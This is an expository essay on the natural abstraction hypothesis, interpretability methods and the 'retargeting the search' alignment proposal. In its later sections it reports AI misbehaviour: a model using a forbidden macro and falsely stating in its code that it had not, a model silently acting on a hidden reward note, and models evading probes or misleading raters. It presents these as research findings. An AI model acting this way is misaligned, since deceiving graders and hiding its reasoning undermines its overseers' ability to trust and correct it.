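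Nobody has yet turned the idea about recurrence into a formal definition. Doing so within the present theory would require a way to treat mathematical facts as uncertain. A person can be unsure whether some thousand-digit number is prime, but ordinary probability theory gives every such fact a probability of 0 or 1. There is a little evidence from practice that networks can converge on a mathematical idea that the theory of natural abstractions can't yet describe. The networks that learned clock arithmetic all seem to have used rotations, although they used different multiples of the angle.

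### What would count against the hypothesis?

A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis can explain away almost any disagreement between two minds by pointing to a difference in their senses, surroundings, limits or goals. Harwood warns that enough of these exceptions would reduce the hypothesis to a "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", the claim that identical minds converge.

Wentworth says the hypothesis would be refuted if general-purpose systems in mostly the same environment failed to converge on the same abstractions because their goals or constraints differed. But it is hard to decide which systems are general-purpose. Wentworth also holds that a fully general system must be able to use nearly all the natural abstractions in its environment, so if researchers classed every system with strange concepts as not general enough, no result could count against the hypothesis.

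A fair test would measure generality separately, by performance on a wide range of tasks chosen before anyone looked inside the systems. It would also limit the systems' data and computing power, because Wentworth accepts that a system with exponentially more of either could manage without natural abstractions. If two systems did equally well on these tasks, but nobody could find an easy way to translate one system's concepts into the other's, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, and different goals could not explain the result.

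Researchers could use less capable systems to test the claim that the pool of concepts is roughly discrete. They could train a series of networks on gears, with rewards that shift gradually across the series from predicting motion to predicting heat. If the networks' internal quantities changed smoothly from speed through various hybrids to temperature, that would be evidence against the claim. If every network represented speed and temperature separately and only weighted them differently, that would support it. Each network would need several tasks, because a single task can reward a hybrid.

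The weakest version of the hypothesis worth defending is that some physical systems have short summaries containing nearly everything a finite observer could use to predict them from far away. This version makes no claim about minds. The gas example supports it, and Harwood's objections don't apply to it. Harwood compares it to the possibility that general relativity is objectively the right account of gravity, even though many intelligent beings will never learn or need it.

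The strongest defensible version of the hypothesis applies to any system that can handle a wide range of new tasks with limited data and computing power. Such a system would already use the most broadly useful summaries of its physical surroundings, and could learn the others with modest effort when it needed them. Its goals, senses and history would determine which of the others it had at a given time. This version still depends on the unproved claim that the pool of useful summaries is roughly discrete. It also doesn't guarantee that the system will already use a particular human concept, especially one tied to human psychology, such as love.

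## What would the hypothesis do for interpretability?

If "tree" is a natural abstraction, a capable network probably has a concept of trees, but researchers still have to find and recognise it. Suppose they find that a unit in an image network, such as a neuron, a direction or a sparse-autoencoder feature, is active for every test picture containing a tree and for no others. They would like to label it "tree". The labelling problem is that the same pictures also fit "leaves", "branching shape", "photograph taken in a park" and countless unnamed categories, and the label is useful only if it also holds for untested inputs, such as a bonsai, a child's drawing or a phone mast disguised as a pine.

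The difference between two candidate labels can matter a great deal. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of methods for tracing causes inside networks, gives the example of a language model that may refuse a request because it represents the request as toxic, or because the request mentions a particular demographic group. Both explanations might fit every test case, but a model that relies on toxicity is much more likely to behave well on new requests.

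Wentworth points out in *The Plan − 2023 Version* that researchers need to know which structure in the network they are describing and to have a precise account of the human concept they are matching it to. A word like "tree" connects the two only weakly, because somebody has to check that the structure matches what readers understand by the word. Ideally, Wentworth would replace the word with something mathematical.

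*FIND* (2023) tested how well the language models of the time could label functions by choosing inputs, observing the outputs and revising their guesses. The best system failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Today's models are far more capable, but even a perfect labeller can't tell which of two meanings is right if both fit everything it has seen.

### What the hypothesis would add

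A simple count shows why a limited pool of concepts would help. We can crudely treat a label's meaning as the set of pictures it applies to. If there are N possible pictures, there are 2ᴺ possible meanings. Testing m pictures leaves 2ᴺ⁻ᵐ meanings that fit the results, and exactly half of those include any given untested picture. Without some further assumption, the tests therefore give no evidence about whether the label applies to the bonsai.

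Now suppose the unit must represent one of about a million concepts in a common pool. If each well-chosen picture rules out half of the remaining candidates, 20 pictures are enough to identify it, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. The calculation is optimistic if the pool contains many very similar concepts, as Steiner suspects. Nearly every picture fits both "tree" and "tree or tall shrub" or neither, so researchers would have to look for pictures that fit only one.

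The hypothesis would also make failed searches more informative. If a capable network must have a certain concept, a researcher who can't find it has a reason to improve the search method. Without the hypothesis, the network may not have the concept. And if networks share their concepts, a label researchers have established in one model is a good first guess for the next. This would save a lot of work, since companies replace their models every few months. Separately trained networks do share many features, though not all.

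These benefits depend on choosing the right part of the network to study. In an exchange with Wentworth, Jenner gave his best guess at how the theory could help: researchers would first find a part of the network that is a natural abstraction, then use a few examples to identify which one it is. Looking at whatever makes an arbitrary neuron fire would not work, because the neuron might not correspond to a natural abstraction.

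### Do researchers choose the wrong units?

Wentworth thinks that interpretability researchers mostly start with the wrong units. They pick something easy to measure, such as a neuron, a direction in the network's activity or a "low-rank" component of its weights, and treat it as the unit in which the network represents concepts. A low-rank component is a part of a large table of weights that can be described with relatively few numbers. In the simplest case, it is the product of one column and one row, so a 4,096 by 4,096 component takes 8,192 numbers to describe instead of nearly 17 million. ROME, a method for editing facts in language models, changes components of this kind.

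On this view, a unit that responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemantic, is a sign that the units were chosen badly. In the rotated gear network, for example, each neuron records a mixture of speed and temperature. Someone who assumed that neurons were the units would wrongly conclude that the network does not represent the two separately.

Sparse autoencoders would handle this example better, because they look for directions instead of neurons. Wentworth objects that looking for directions is also a choice made in advance. Some people who use these tools have similar doubts. A post by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, questions the assumption that a network's activity breaks down into clean features.

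Others reply that polysemantic units are unavoidable because the world is endlessly complicated. Wentworth used to agree, but he now compares this argument to representing a network as a decision tree, finding that the tree has to be enormous, and concluding that nobody could ever understand the network. The tree's size may only show that a decision tree was the wrong way to describe the network. He changed his mind partly because evolved gene regulatory networks are full of recognisable patterns, even though random mutations can connect almost any regulator to any other.

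He also argues that concepts don't have to be exact, as long as the error is small everywhere. Let U(x) be how good an outcome x really is and V(x) an imperfect measure of it that is never wrong by more than ε. If x\* is the outcome that scores highest on V, and x° is the one that is really best, then

U(x\*) ≥ V(x\*) − ε ≥ V(x°) − ε ≥ U(x°) − 2ε.

Choosing by the imperfect measure therefore gives a result at most 2ε worse than choosing by the true one. The danger is a measure that works well in familiar cases and fails elsewhere. In the standard story, Soviet planners who counted nails got huge numbers of tiny, useless ones, and planners who weighed nails got a few useless lumps of metal. Similarly, a "tree" unit is usable if it is slightly unreliable on all pictures, but not if it is perfect on photographs and random on drawings.

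Wentworth cites mutual information as evidence that more robust definitions exist. Engineers might try to stop a device from leaking secrets by making sure that its radio noise has zero correlation with its internal signals, but the device can still leak. If a signal X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and the device leaks X², the correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper learns whether the signal was 0. The mutual information is 0.92 bits, which exposes the leak. If the mutual information were zero, no analysis of the noise could reveal anything about the signal. Wentworth wants equally robust definitions of ordinary concepts, but nobody has produced one for "tree".

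He hopes for a "grand theorem" showing that certain structures in any trained or evolved system come to match certain structures in its environment. This would solve both sides of the labelling problem, because researchers would know which units to look for in a network and what each one represents.

### Is the theory necessary?

Chan, Lang and Jenner agree that interpretability must connect a network's activity to real things, but they don't think the field is missing a crucial idea. Researchers usually understand a network's inputs. If they can work out how the network transforms those inputs, they can test a guess about what a unit means. For instance, the claim that a unit detects cars is more convincing if the unit takes its input from detectors for wheels and windows in the right places.

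Wentworth answered that a neural network already is a circuit with known inputs, so if these were enough, there would be no interpretability problem. In his view, the method has worked where the circuits were small and researchers already had the right mathematical concepts, as with edge detectors or the rotations in clock arithmetic, but fails in the later layers of image networks, where nobody has an equally exact description of what the units might represent. Jenner agreed that existing successes were mostly of this simple kind, but was less sure that a theory of abstraction was the way to get beyond them.

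Their disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Researchers can learn something useful about a network without knowing its natural units, and by 2026 they had done so many times. Wentworth's argument concerns a more demanding use, writing a goal into a powerful system in terms of its own concepts. A label that fails on unusual inputs could be harmless when researchers are only studying a network but disastrous when a goal depends on it.

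### Attempts to apply the theory

One early experiment tested a simpler idea than natural latents. Wentworth looked for a standard statistical model, naive Bayes, inside equations that biologists had fitted to the way *E. coli* bacteria move towards food. The conditions for a match were linear, so he could solve them, but tiny changes in the numbers produced a completely different match. He concluded that his definition of "contains this model" was too loose and left out constraints that people take for granted.

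In 2022 he ran small experiments on networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The experiments used the idea behind the Telephone Theorem, that an abstraction is the information that survives at a distance. He reported that calculating "local" abstractions in a small image generator worked quite well. But he later explained that he had been satisfied if an edit moved any part of the image in any natural way, which is a low standard.

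In the most ambitious attempt, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months in late 2023 and early 2024 trying to build an image editor. They tried to find natural latents inside a standard image-generating network. If these matched human concepts, a user could change one latent and, say, move one person's head without changing the rest of the picture. They took the easiest shortcut at every step, hoping either to get lucky or to learn from the failure. It did not work very well, and they learned little from it. They came to regard the project as "a pretty major mistake". Several weeks of applying natural latents to fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable.

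This is weak evidence against the hypothesis. The shortcuts may have missed natural latents that were there, and Wentworth said the results were about as good as the earlier ones on digits, but judged by a higher standard. The attempt does count against the theory's usefulness as a tool. Three years after Wentworth proposed testing the hypothesis, the theory had not helped anyone find a concept in a network that existing methods would have missed.

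Their choice of image networks was controversial. Wentworth argued that text is already a high-level description, so a pattern involving the words "human" and "dog" reveals only indirectly how humans and dogs behave. An image network has to build those concepts up from patches of colour, and he wants to understand that step. Several interpretability researchers disagreed, saying that text is much cleaner than pixels and that the general laws of how networks learn are probably much the same for both.

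By the end of 2025, the focus had moved from the structure of the world to how networks encode it. In his 2025 update, Wentworth calls the new approach "mind-first". Researchers would train several kinds of network on images or video of real physical systems and look for laws governing how the networks encode patterns in the data, ideally without already knowing what those patterns are. They could then use the laws to read natural abstractions out of any trained network.

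So far this approach has produced candidate tools rather than results. One is singular learning theory, which studies how the geometry of a network's possible weights affects what it learns. Another is the study of when a network can carry out the same calculation by two different routes, which turned up sparse activity as an approximate solution. Wentworth's closest attempt at the central question is a sketch that he says is probably not the right approach. The mathematics of natural latents doesn't fill this gap, because it specifies which information a system must pass on but very little about how a network would store it.

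### When does a concept become a direction?

Other researchers have made progress on a narrow version of the same question. Probes and steering both assume that a concept corresponds to one direction, whatever else is in the input. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) shows when training produces such a direction.

Their simplest case has objects that are square or circular and red or blue. Let **a** be the part of the network's average activity that changes sign when the shape changes, whatever the colour. Let **d** be the part that changes sign when either the shape or the colour changes, but not when both do. Going from a circle to a square then changes the activity by 2(**a** + **d**) for red objects and by 2(**a** − **d**) for blue ones. If **a** and **d** are perpendicular, the cosine similarity between the two changes is

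α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = |**d**|² / |**a**|².

When ν is 0, α is 1, and "square" is the same direction for red and blue objects. When the two parts are equally strong, α is 0, and the directions for the two colours have nothing in common.

This determines how well a probe works on new inputs. If researchers train a probe for shape on red objects and use it on blue ones, its error rate is roughly

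Φ(−r · α),

where r measures how well separated the blue squares and circles are, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With r = 2, the probe is wrong 2% of the time if α is 1, 25% of the time if α is 1/3, and half the time if α is 0. The network may represent shape perfectly well for blue objects in that last case, but the researchers would be looking in the wrong direction.

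For a linear network with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues proved that the ratio at the end of training is

ν = √(ν_input · ν_target),

where ν_input and ν_target are the same ratio for the raw inputs and for the outputs that the network learns to produce. If they are 1 and 1/4, ν is 1/2 and α is 1/3. If the training labels simply name the shape and the colour, ν_target is 0 and the direction becomes perfectly consistent. The next word in a text is a much messier target, so the theory doesn't promise language models such tidy directions.

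Adding layers makes the final direction more consistent if the targets are tidier than the inputs. Smaller starting weights bring the network closer to perfect consistency at some point during training, though it may drift away later. Real networks also apply a nonlinear function to each neuron's input. Yang and colleagues proved that, in very wide networks, two common kinds of function can't improve a positive α and generally reduce it. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, perfect labels no longer guarantee a consistent direction.

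They used this result to improve probes for real models by temporarily removing one nonlinear step just before the activity they wanted to read. This made the directions more consistent for all 18 concepts they tested in the language model Gemma 4. Each concept was a relation between two languages, such as English and Spanish. The probes did at least as well as before on 17 of the 18, but the average gain was about one percentage point. The exact theory covers only two concepts at a time in simplified networks, so we can't use it to predict how consistent a direction for "toxicity" would be in a large model.

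This work makes Wentworth's complaint about chosen units more precise. Shape is an equally natural concept in all these networks, but whether a network represents it with a single direction depends on the targets, the depth and the starting weights. So the hypothesis could be true even if a probe trained in one context failed in another. But Yang and colleagues learned this without a general theory of abstraction, which is the sort of progress Chan, Lang and Jenner expected.

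### What the tools of 2026 recover

Sparse autoencoders have unpredictable gaps, and their features still need labels. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that such tools "don't speak for themselves". Even a correct label doesn't show what a network uses a feature for. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed features for security risks and unsafe code in Claude Mythos Preview, the model became more aggressive, perhaps because it had been using those features to recognise what to avoid.

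A newer tool makes labelling part of the training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models to work together. One receives a list of numbers, h, from the network under study and writes a description of it in ordinary language. The other sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. If its reconstruction is ĥ, and h̄ is the average activity, the pair's score is

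1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. After initial practice at summarising text, the pairs scored 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised their scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the useful information was in what the words meant rather than in a private code between the two models. Descriptions made of human concepts can therefore recover well over half of the variation in these models' activity.

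This is encouraging for the hypothesis, but the models learned from human writing, so they may have copied its concepts. The reconstructing model also started as a copy of the early layers of the network under study, so a description that paraphrased the original text might produce similar activity without revealing anything about the network's plans.

Some experiments show that descriptions of a model's activity can do more than paraphrase the text. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a couplet to finish whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its activity mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and converted both versions back into activity. When they added the difference to the model's activity, the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead about half the time.

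The tool also helped explain why early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker, sometimes before any plausible clue appeared. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in Russian.

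The descriptions are unreliable in their details. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about particulars, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. Researchers can check these claims against the text, but they can't check a claim about what the model believes that way.

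Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found an indirect check for one such belief, the model's belief that it is being tested. They compared tests with ordinary use, made some tests more realistic, and steered the model's awareness of being tested. How often the descriptions mentioned testing rose and fell as expected, even when the model's written reasoning hardly mentioned it. This is a sensible response to the labelling problem, since it checks whether a label still fits in new situations. But it must be repeated for every concept, and it can't cover situations nobody has thought of.

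Two leading teams have meanwhile become less interested in complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's study of test awareness in an earlier Claude model as an influence. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to concentrate on breaking networks down into understandable components, and now gives priority to catching misbehaviour that models don't put into words and to finding its causes.

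Wentworth could take these changes as a sign that researchers can't fully decompose a network without knowing its natural units. The teams give more practical reasons, mainly that models need monitoring now. Either way, nobody has a dictionary of a large model's concepts that can be trusted on unfamiliar inputs.

### Dangerous reasoning in unfamiliar concepts

A monitor that recognises only human concepts could miss reasoning that uses others. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, this is less likely but still possible. The natural abstractions may include many concepts that people haven't discovered yet, as AlphaZero's chess suggests, and a system much more capable than people would presumably find more of them. People might be able to learn such a concept, but probably not in time to notice a plan that relies on it.

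The misbehaviour that researchers have caught so far has involved familiar human concepts, such as "rule", "grader" and "mislead". In one training exercise, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of automated shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Descriptions of the model's internal activity mentioned a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it, although the model wrote nothing about either.

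A tool that describes activity in English can't show how common unfamiliar concepts are, because it will mostly catch reasoning that English can describe. At least a fifth of the variation in activity remains unexplained even in the best cases. Some of that is probably noise or grammatical detail, but nobody knows how much. The question is becoming more urgent because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

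Training can also change where a network represents a concept. If developers penalise a network whenever a probe detects deception, the network can reduce the penalty by becoming honest or by representing deception where the probe doesn't detect it. The hypothesis suggests that a useful concept would survive the penalty, but it doesn't predict where in the network the concept would then be represented.

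### Shared concepts and deception

Convergence might also make a system better at misleading people. A system that describes the world in human concepts can predict what people will notice and which explanations will convince them. Wentworth and others have pointed out that ordinary training may encourage it to mislead them. Human raters make predictable mistakes, so a system that learns to predict their ratings accurately must learn those mistakes too. It then has separate concepts for "the task is done" and "the rater will think the task is done", and training rewards it for acting on the second whenever the two differ.

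A system with alien concepts could still learn by trial and error to mislead people if deception was rewarded. It would probably need more practice than a system that shared human concepts, and researchers would have more trouble finding out what it was doing. Shared concepts therefore help the system deceive people and help researchers understand the system. Which side gains more depends on whether researchers can find the relevant concepts and whether the system's behaviour depends on them.

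In one simple case, both conditions held. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but added a note to its instructions showing that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions of its activity did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions and used the difference between the two versions to steer the model, it gave odd numbers much more often.

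## How is retargeting the search supposed to work?

The steering experiments on Claude Opus 4.6 changed single answers. Retargeting the search is more ambitious, because researchers would find the process that makes a network's plans and set its goal to a concept they choose. Wentworth proposed it in 2022 in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, and it was still the last step of his research plan in the 2025 update to *The Plan*.

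### The proposal

The proposal makes two assumptions. First, some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis must hold, so that the network has an internal concept for a suitable alignment target. Wentworth's candidate targets include human values, the user's intention, imitation of a human, and corrigibility, which roughly means accepting correction from people. Second, the network must have developed a general-purpose search, a process that takes any goal from a wide class and returns a plan for reaching it.

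Researchers would then identify the network's concept for the target, identify the search, and set the search's goal to that concept, either by rewiring the network or by changing the search's input. Wentworth expects identifying the concept to be more like writing the target in the network's own terms than looking through a list of concepts. He also expects researchers would have to repeat the edit throughout training, while the search is only partly formed. Otherwise, a capable system with the wrong goal might appear before anyone corrected it.

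*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the source of both the second assumption and the problem that the proposal is meant to solve. In one of its examples, an agent earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to plan routes to doors or to red things. Both goals earn the same reward until the agent enters a maze with blue doors and red furniture. Inner alignment means making the agent's own goal match the one that training rewards. Outer alignment means making the rewarded goal match what people want. In this example, outer alignment would fail if people wanted the agent to leave the building and some of the doors led to cupboards.

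Retargeting would solve the inner problem directly, because researchers would set the network's goal to "door" regardless of what goal training had produced, but it would not help with the cupboards. Wentworth says the method is not robust enough to try on a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous, and he would want a target that fails gracefully. Whether a network has a concept that could serve as such a target is a separate question from whether anyone could install it.

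Wentworth also argues that it might not matter much if the assumptions are false, because other alignment schemes that rely on interpretability would probably run into problems too, and a system without a general-purpose search might not be very dangerous. The second point is weaker because it holds only if dangerous capability requires that kind of search. Some of his critics expect powerful systems to work mainly by specialised rules, and such systems could be dangerous without having a goal to replace.

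### Planning without listing plans

Wentworth wrote a second post, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), to explain that he meant something broader by "search" than many readers had pictured. They had in mind a search that produces complete plans, scores each one and keeps the best.

His example is a trip to buy groceries. With a dozen shops and 40 half-hour slots in the week, there would be 480 combinations, even before considering routes. A busy shopper doesn't check them all. She starts with her diary, because time is her tightest constraint, and finds three free slots. There are shops everywhere, so she can choose the location later. Frozen food has to go straight home, so she picks the slot at the end of the day, and then the shop nearest to where she will be. She makes a good plan without comparing it with any other complete plan.

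Dividing a problem up like this can save a lot of work. A plan with ten choices and ten options for each has ten billion complete versions. If the planner can settle the choices one at a time, it has to check at most 100 options. Leon Lang asked in a comment whether solving each subproblem would still involve trial and error. Wentworth replied that trial and error is fine for small subproblems, and that most of the work is in reducing a big problem to small ones.

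A search also needs heuristics, rules of thumb about where to look first. One general way to make them, called relaxation, is to ignore most of the constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and use its solution as a guide to the full problem. The shopper did this when she started by thinking only about time.

Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) uses "search" more narrowly, for processes that evaluate many candidates before returning the best. By that definition, the standard method of solving simultaneous equations is not a search, because it calculates the answer directly. But retargeting needs a process whose goal researchers can change while leaving the rest alone, however many candidates it evaluates. The equation-solving method is such a process, because it will find the new solution if we change the numbers on the right-hand side of the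 equations.

### A maze with 100 cells

Take a maze on a grid of ten columns and ten rows. Each step leads one cell up, down, left or right, unless there is a wall in the way. To relax the problem, ignore the walls and allow movement in any direction. The shortest route is then a straight line, whose length is

h = √[(difference in columns)² + (difference in rows)²].

A\*, a standard route-finding algorithm, can use this as its heuristic. For each cell it has reached, it adds h to the number of steps taken to get there, and explores the cell with the lowest total first.

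Suppose the start is at column 4, row 4, and the destination is at column 10, row 10. The search has reached cell A, at column 7, row 6, in five steps, and cell B, at column 4, row 2, in two. The straight-line distance to the destination is 5 from A and 10 from B. Adding the steps taken to the distance left gives 10 for A and 12 for B, so the search continues from A and returns to B if A is a dead end. If the destination moves to column 1, row 1, the same rule gives 12.8 for A and 5.2 for B, so the search continues from B instead.

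An agent could also store the true walking distance from every cell to the destination, then get there without searching by always stepping to the open neighbour with the lowest number. That table takes 100 entries for one destination and 10,000 for all 100, or 4,950 without the zeros and duplicates. The search needs its short procedure, the distance rule and a map of the walls, which can stand in only 180 places between cells. In a maze of 10,000 cells, the tables would need 100 million entries, while the map would cover 19,800 possible walls.

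The searching agent is also much easier to redirect. Researchers could send it elsewhere by changing two coordinates, but to redirect an agent with one table they would have to replace nearly every entry. The table is faster, though, because it gives the next step immediately, while the search may have to explore much of the maze first. Whether a search is favoured therefore depends on how training trades memory against time.

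### Why might training favour a search?

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training tends to favour compact solutions, and that a search is a compact substitute for a long list of actions. Even an agent trained on one maze might learn to solve mazes in general, if that maze is so long that listing its turns would take more space than storing a search procedure.

Variety strengthens the argument, and they give a toy model of how. Suppose an environment has N situations, each of which needs completely different behaviour. Let P be the amount of optimisation that training can do, measured by how many times it can halve the set of possible behaviours. Training can tune the network's behaviour directly, but must divide that effort among all N situations. Alternatively, it can spend f(x) of its effort on building a search, which then contributes x halvings of its own in every situation. The total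 for each situation is

(P − f(x)) / N + x,

and the model assumes that training finds the x that makes this largest. For illustration, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x²:

| Number of situations | Contribution of direct tuning | Contribution of search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 997.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 |

With ten situations, training does nearly all the work in advance, while with a thousand, the best result comes from putting everything into the search. Real situations have a lot in common, so this comparison overstates how much work direct tuning takes. Hubinger and colleagues also list influences against search. A penalty on running time should discourage it, and training in small steps may never find a search that is useless until it is nearly complete.

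Wentworth supports the compactness argument by pointing out that solutions that depend on fewer weights take up more volume in the space of possible settings. Suppose a network has 100 weights with ten possible settings each. A solution that depends on 20 of them leaves 10⁸⁰ ways to set the rest, while one that depends on 30 leaves only 10⁷⁰. Choosing settings at random would be ten billion times as likely to produce the first solution. Training doesn't choose at random, but Wentworth expects it to have a similar bias towards solutions that use few weights.

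He adds an argument from recursion, the use of a procedure within itself. A planner looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle may first look for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento. This is another route-finding problem, so the same procedure can solve it if it accepts a new destination. A network that solves problems by breaking them into smaller ones would therefore benefit from a search whose goal it can change, and it would change that goal all the time.

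Natural abstractions are also a source of heuristics. Many heuristics depend on the environment rather than on a particular goal, so they remain useful when the goal changes. For example, straight-line distance is useful for most road trips, and a busy person should check their diary first whether they are planning a holiday or a visit to the gym. Wentworth gives two reasons for this. First, goals in the same environment share constraints, such as the laws of physics and limited money. Second, because of natural abstraction, only a few quantities matter at a distance, and controlling them helps with many goals. Someone using a gear to drive a pump and someone using it to drive a clock both need to control its speed.

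Experiments give some support to the step from varied tasks to general methods. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers on mixtures of tasks. In one experiment, the network saw a sequence of balls drawn from an urn and had to predict the next. When the training data included only a few urns, the network behaved as though it had memorised them and was working out which one the balls came from. When there were many, it estimated the urn's proportions from the sequence, which also works for new urns. Wurgaft and colleagues could predict these changes almost perfectly by assuming that training trades off a method's accuracy against its complexity.

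With a moderate number of urns, networks learned the general method first, then went back to memorising as training continued. Estimating proportions is also much simpler than planning, so the experiment supports only one step of Wentworth's argument. More direct evidence comes from looking for planning inside trained networks.

### Would a limited budget favour something else?

Vendrov objected that compactness matters less than speed in real training. The shortest program for a task may be hopelessly slow. For example, a very short program can sort cards by shuffling them until they happen to be in order, but this takes 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten cards. Human programmers often prefer short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Training a network instead favours the most accurate behaviour within limits on computation, which might be 50 steps in sequence,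 100 million multiplications in each, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Any computation used for search is unavailable for a better set of direct rules. Vendrov therefore expected training to produce a diffuse bundle of heuristics, except on tasks such as randomly generated mazes, which have few shortcuts to learn.

Vendrov also questioned whether training favours short descriptions at all. Weight decay, a common training technique, keeps a network's weights small, but small weights don't obviously give a network a short description. And if networks like GPT-3 used few of their weights, developers should have been able to shrink them by a factor of 10 or 100, but in practice they could only shrink them by a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, replied that even a factor of two would mean a great deal of unused freedom. That freedom might also be spread over combinations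 of weights, so deleting individual weights wouldn't remove it.

A recent theorem bears on the point about small weights. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store each weight with fixed precision. If the shortest program for a function has K bits, the smallest total weight of a network that computes it, in units of the smallest possible weight, approaches

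K / log₂ K

as K grows. For a program of a million bits, that is about 50,000. Small weights and short programs are therefore closely linked in networks of this kind. But the result describes the best possible network, which training may not find, and it places no limit on running time. It answers Vendrov's doubt about weight decay better than the main objection about speed.

The link between simplicity and success is also less well established than Wentworth suggested when he called the volume argument the main explanation of why large networks generalise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) surveys explanations of this kind and concludes that they lack a proof connecting an individual model's simplicity to how well it generalises.

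Vendrov partly changed position after reading Wentworth's second post. Because general methods for producing heuristics exist, Vendrov came to see an internal search like A\* as considerably more likely, despite the computation it requires. But Vendrov thought the recursion argument applied only to networks that can loop, which excluded the transformers of 2022. That exception is less important now, because a language model that writes out its reasoning runs through its layers again for every word and can read what it has already written. This gives it a kind of loop and far more than 50 steps in sequence.

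### Which goal would researchers replace?

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised several objections in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. One was that a system that can perform only 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or even a million, but most of its skill would then lie in producing good candidates, and changing how it chooses among them might achieve little. For instance, if an agent only ever proposes routes to the north-east corner of a maze, asking it for the route that ends closest to the south-west corner won't get it to that corner.

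Wentworth replied that this was an objection to brute force, and that relaxation can generate suitable heuristics for a new goal. Shah then distinguished two kinds of system. In one, the whole system is a single search with a permanent goal, so training would not favor keeping its heuristics general and would fill it with shortcuts for that goal. In the other, the search is a tool that the rest of the system uses for one goal after another. That search could be general, but whatever chooses the goals would matter more than the search.

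Wentworth had the second kind in mind. Shah asked whether he meant to replace the part that chooses goals with a fixed concept. Shah also asked why, if that wouldn't cripple the system, training hadn't already done the same with the concept of reward.

Wentworth answered that the search sets many of its goals itself when it creates subproblems, and that researchers should leave those alone. They would change only the "outermost call", the use of the search that all the others serve. Suppose an agent wants to reach the north-east corner of the maze and must first get through a gap in a wall. It runs the search again with the gap as its destination. If researchers changed only the outermost destination to the south-west corner, the agent would choose new gaps for itself, but if they forced every run to aim for that corner, it could no longer plan its way through gaps.

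Shah accepted that a trained system could plausibly work this way, and that the objection about cost did not clearly apply to it. But he expected real systems to rely more on skills tuned to their training, with search in a minor role, and was unsure where such a system would keep its concepts. They also disagreed about whether retargeting would work on people. Shah expected it to fail, while Wentworth thought that somebody with complete access to an adult's brain could do it, though the result would be single-minded and quite unlike a normal human. Wentworth's reason was that people already take on all sorts of goals at work. For example, one colleague's tasks had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas.

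The answer about the outermost call shows that retargeting is coherent, but it makes the second step harder. If every run of the search uses the same machinery, a probe for the current goal will respond to subgoals as well as to the final goal. Researchers would have to work out which goal the others serve, and make sure the system didn't restore it after they replaced it. An assistant that takes its tasks from users may have a new outermost goal in every conversation. Researchers would then have to change whatever turns a request into a goal, which is close to the part of the system that Shah was worried about.

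### The chess-engine objection

Another commenter argued that the best methods for a fixed amount of computing power can't be general. The chess engine Stockfish combines a search, which could serve other goals, with heuristics that estimate who is going to win. If somebody redirected it to keep as many pawns as possible, the search would still work, but the heuristics would still give a high score to sacrificing a pawn for a winning attack. Stockfish can also use a table of solved endgames, which would be useless for the new goal, just as the table of distances is useless when the destination in the maze moves.

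This matters because good heuristics make a search many times faster. If a player has 30 possible moves each turn, looking six turns ahead means considering 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences. A heuristic that reliably narrows each choice to three moves leaves 3⁶, or 729. If that heuristic works for only one goal, a retargeted engine would have to examine a million times as many sequences until it learned a new heuristic. In the commenter's view, a system could therefore have a good concept of human values and still be far worse at promoting them than at pursuing the goal it was trained on.

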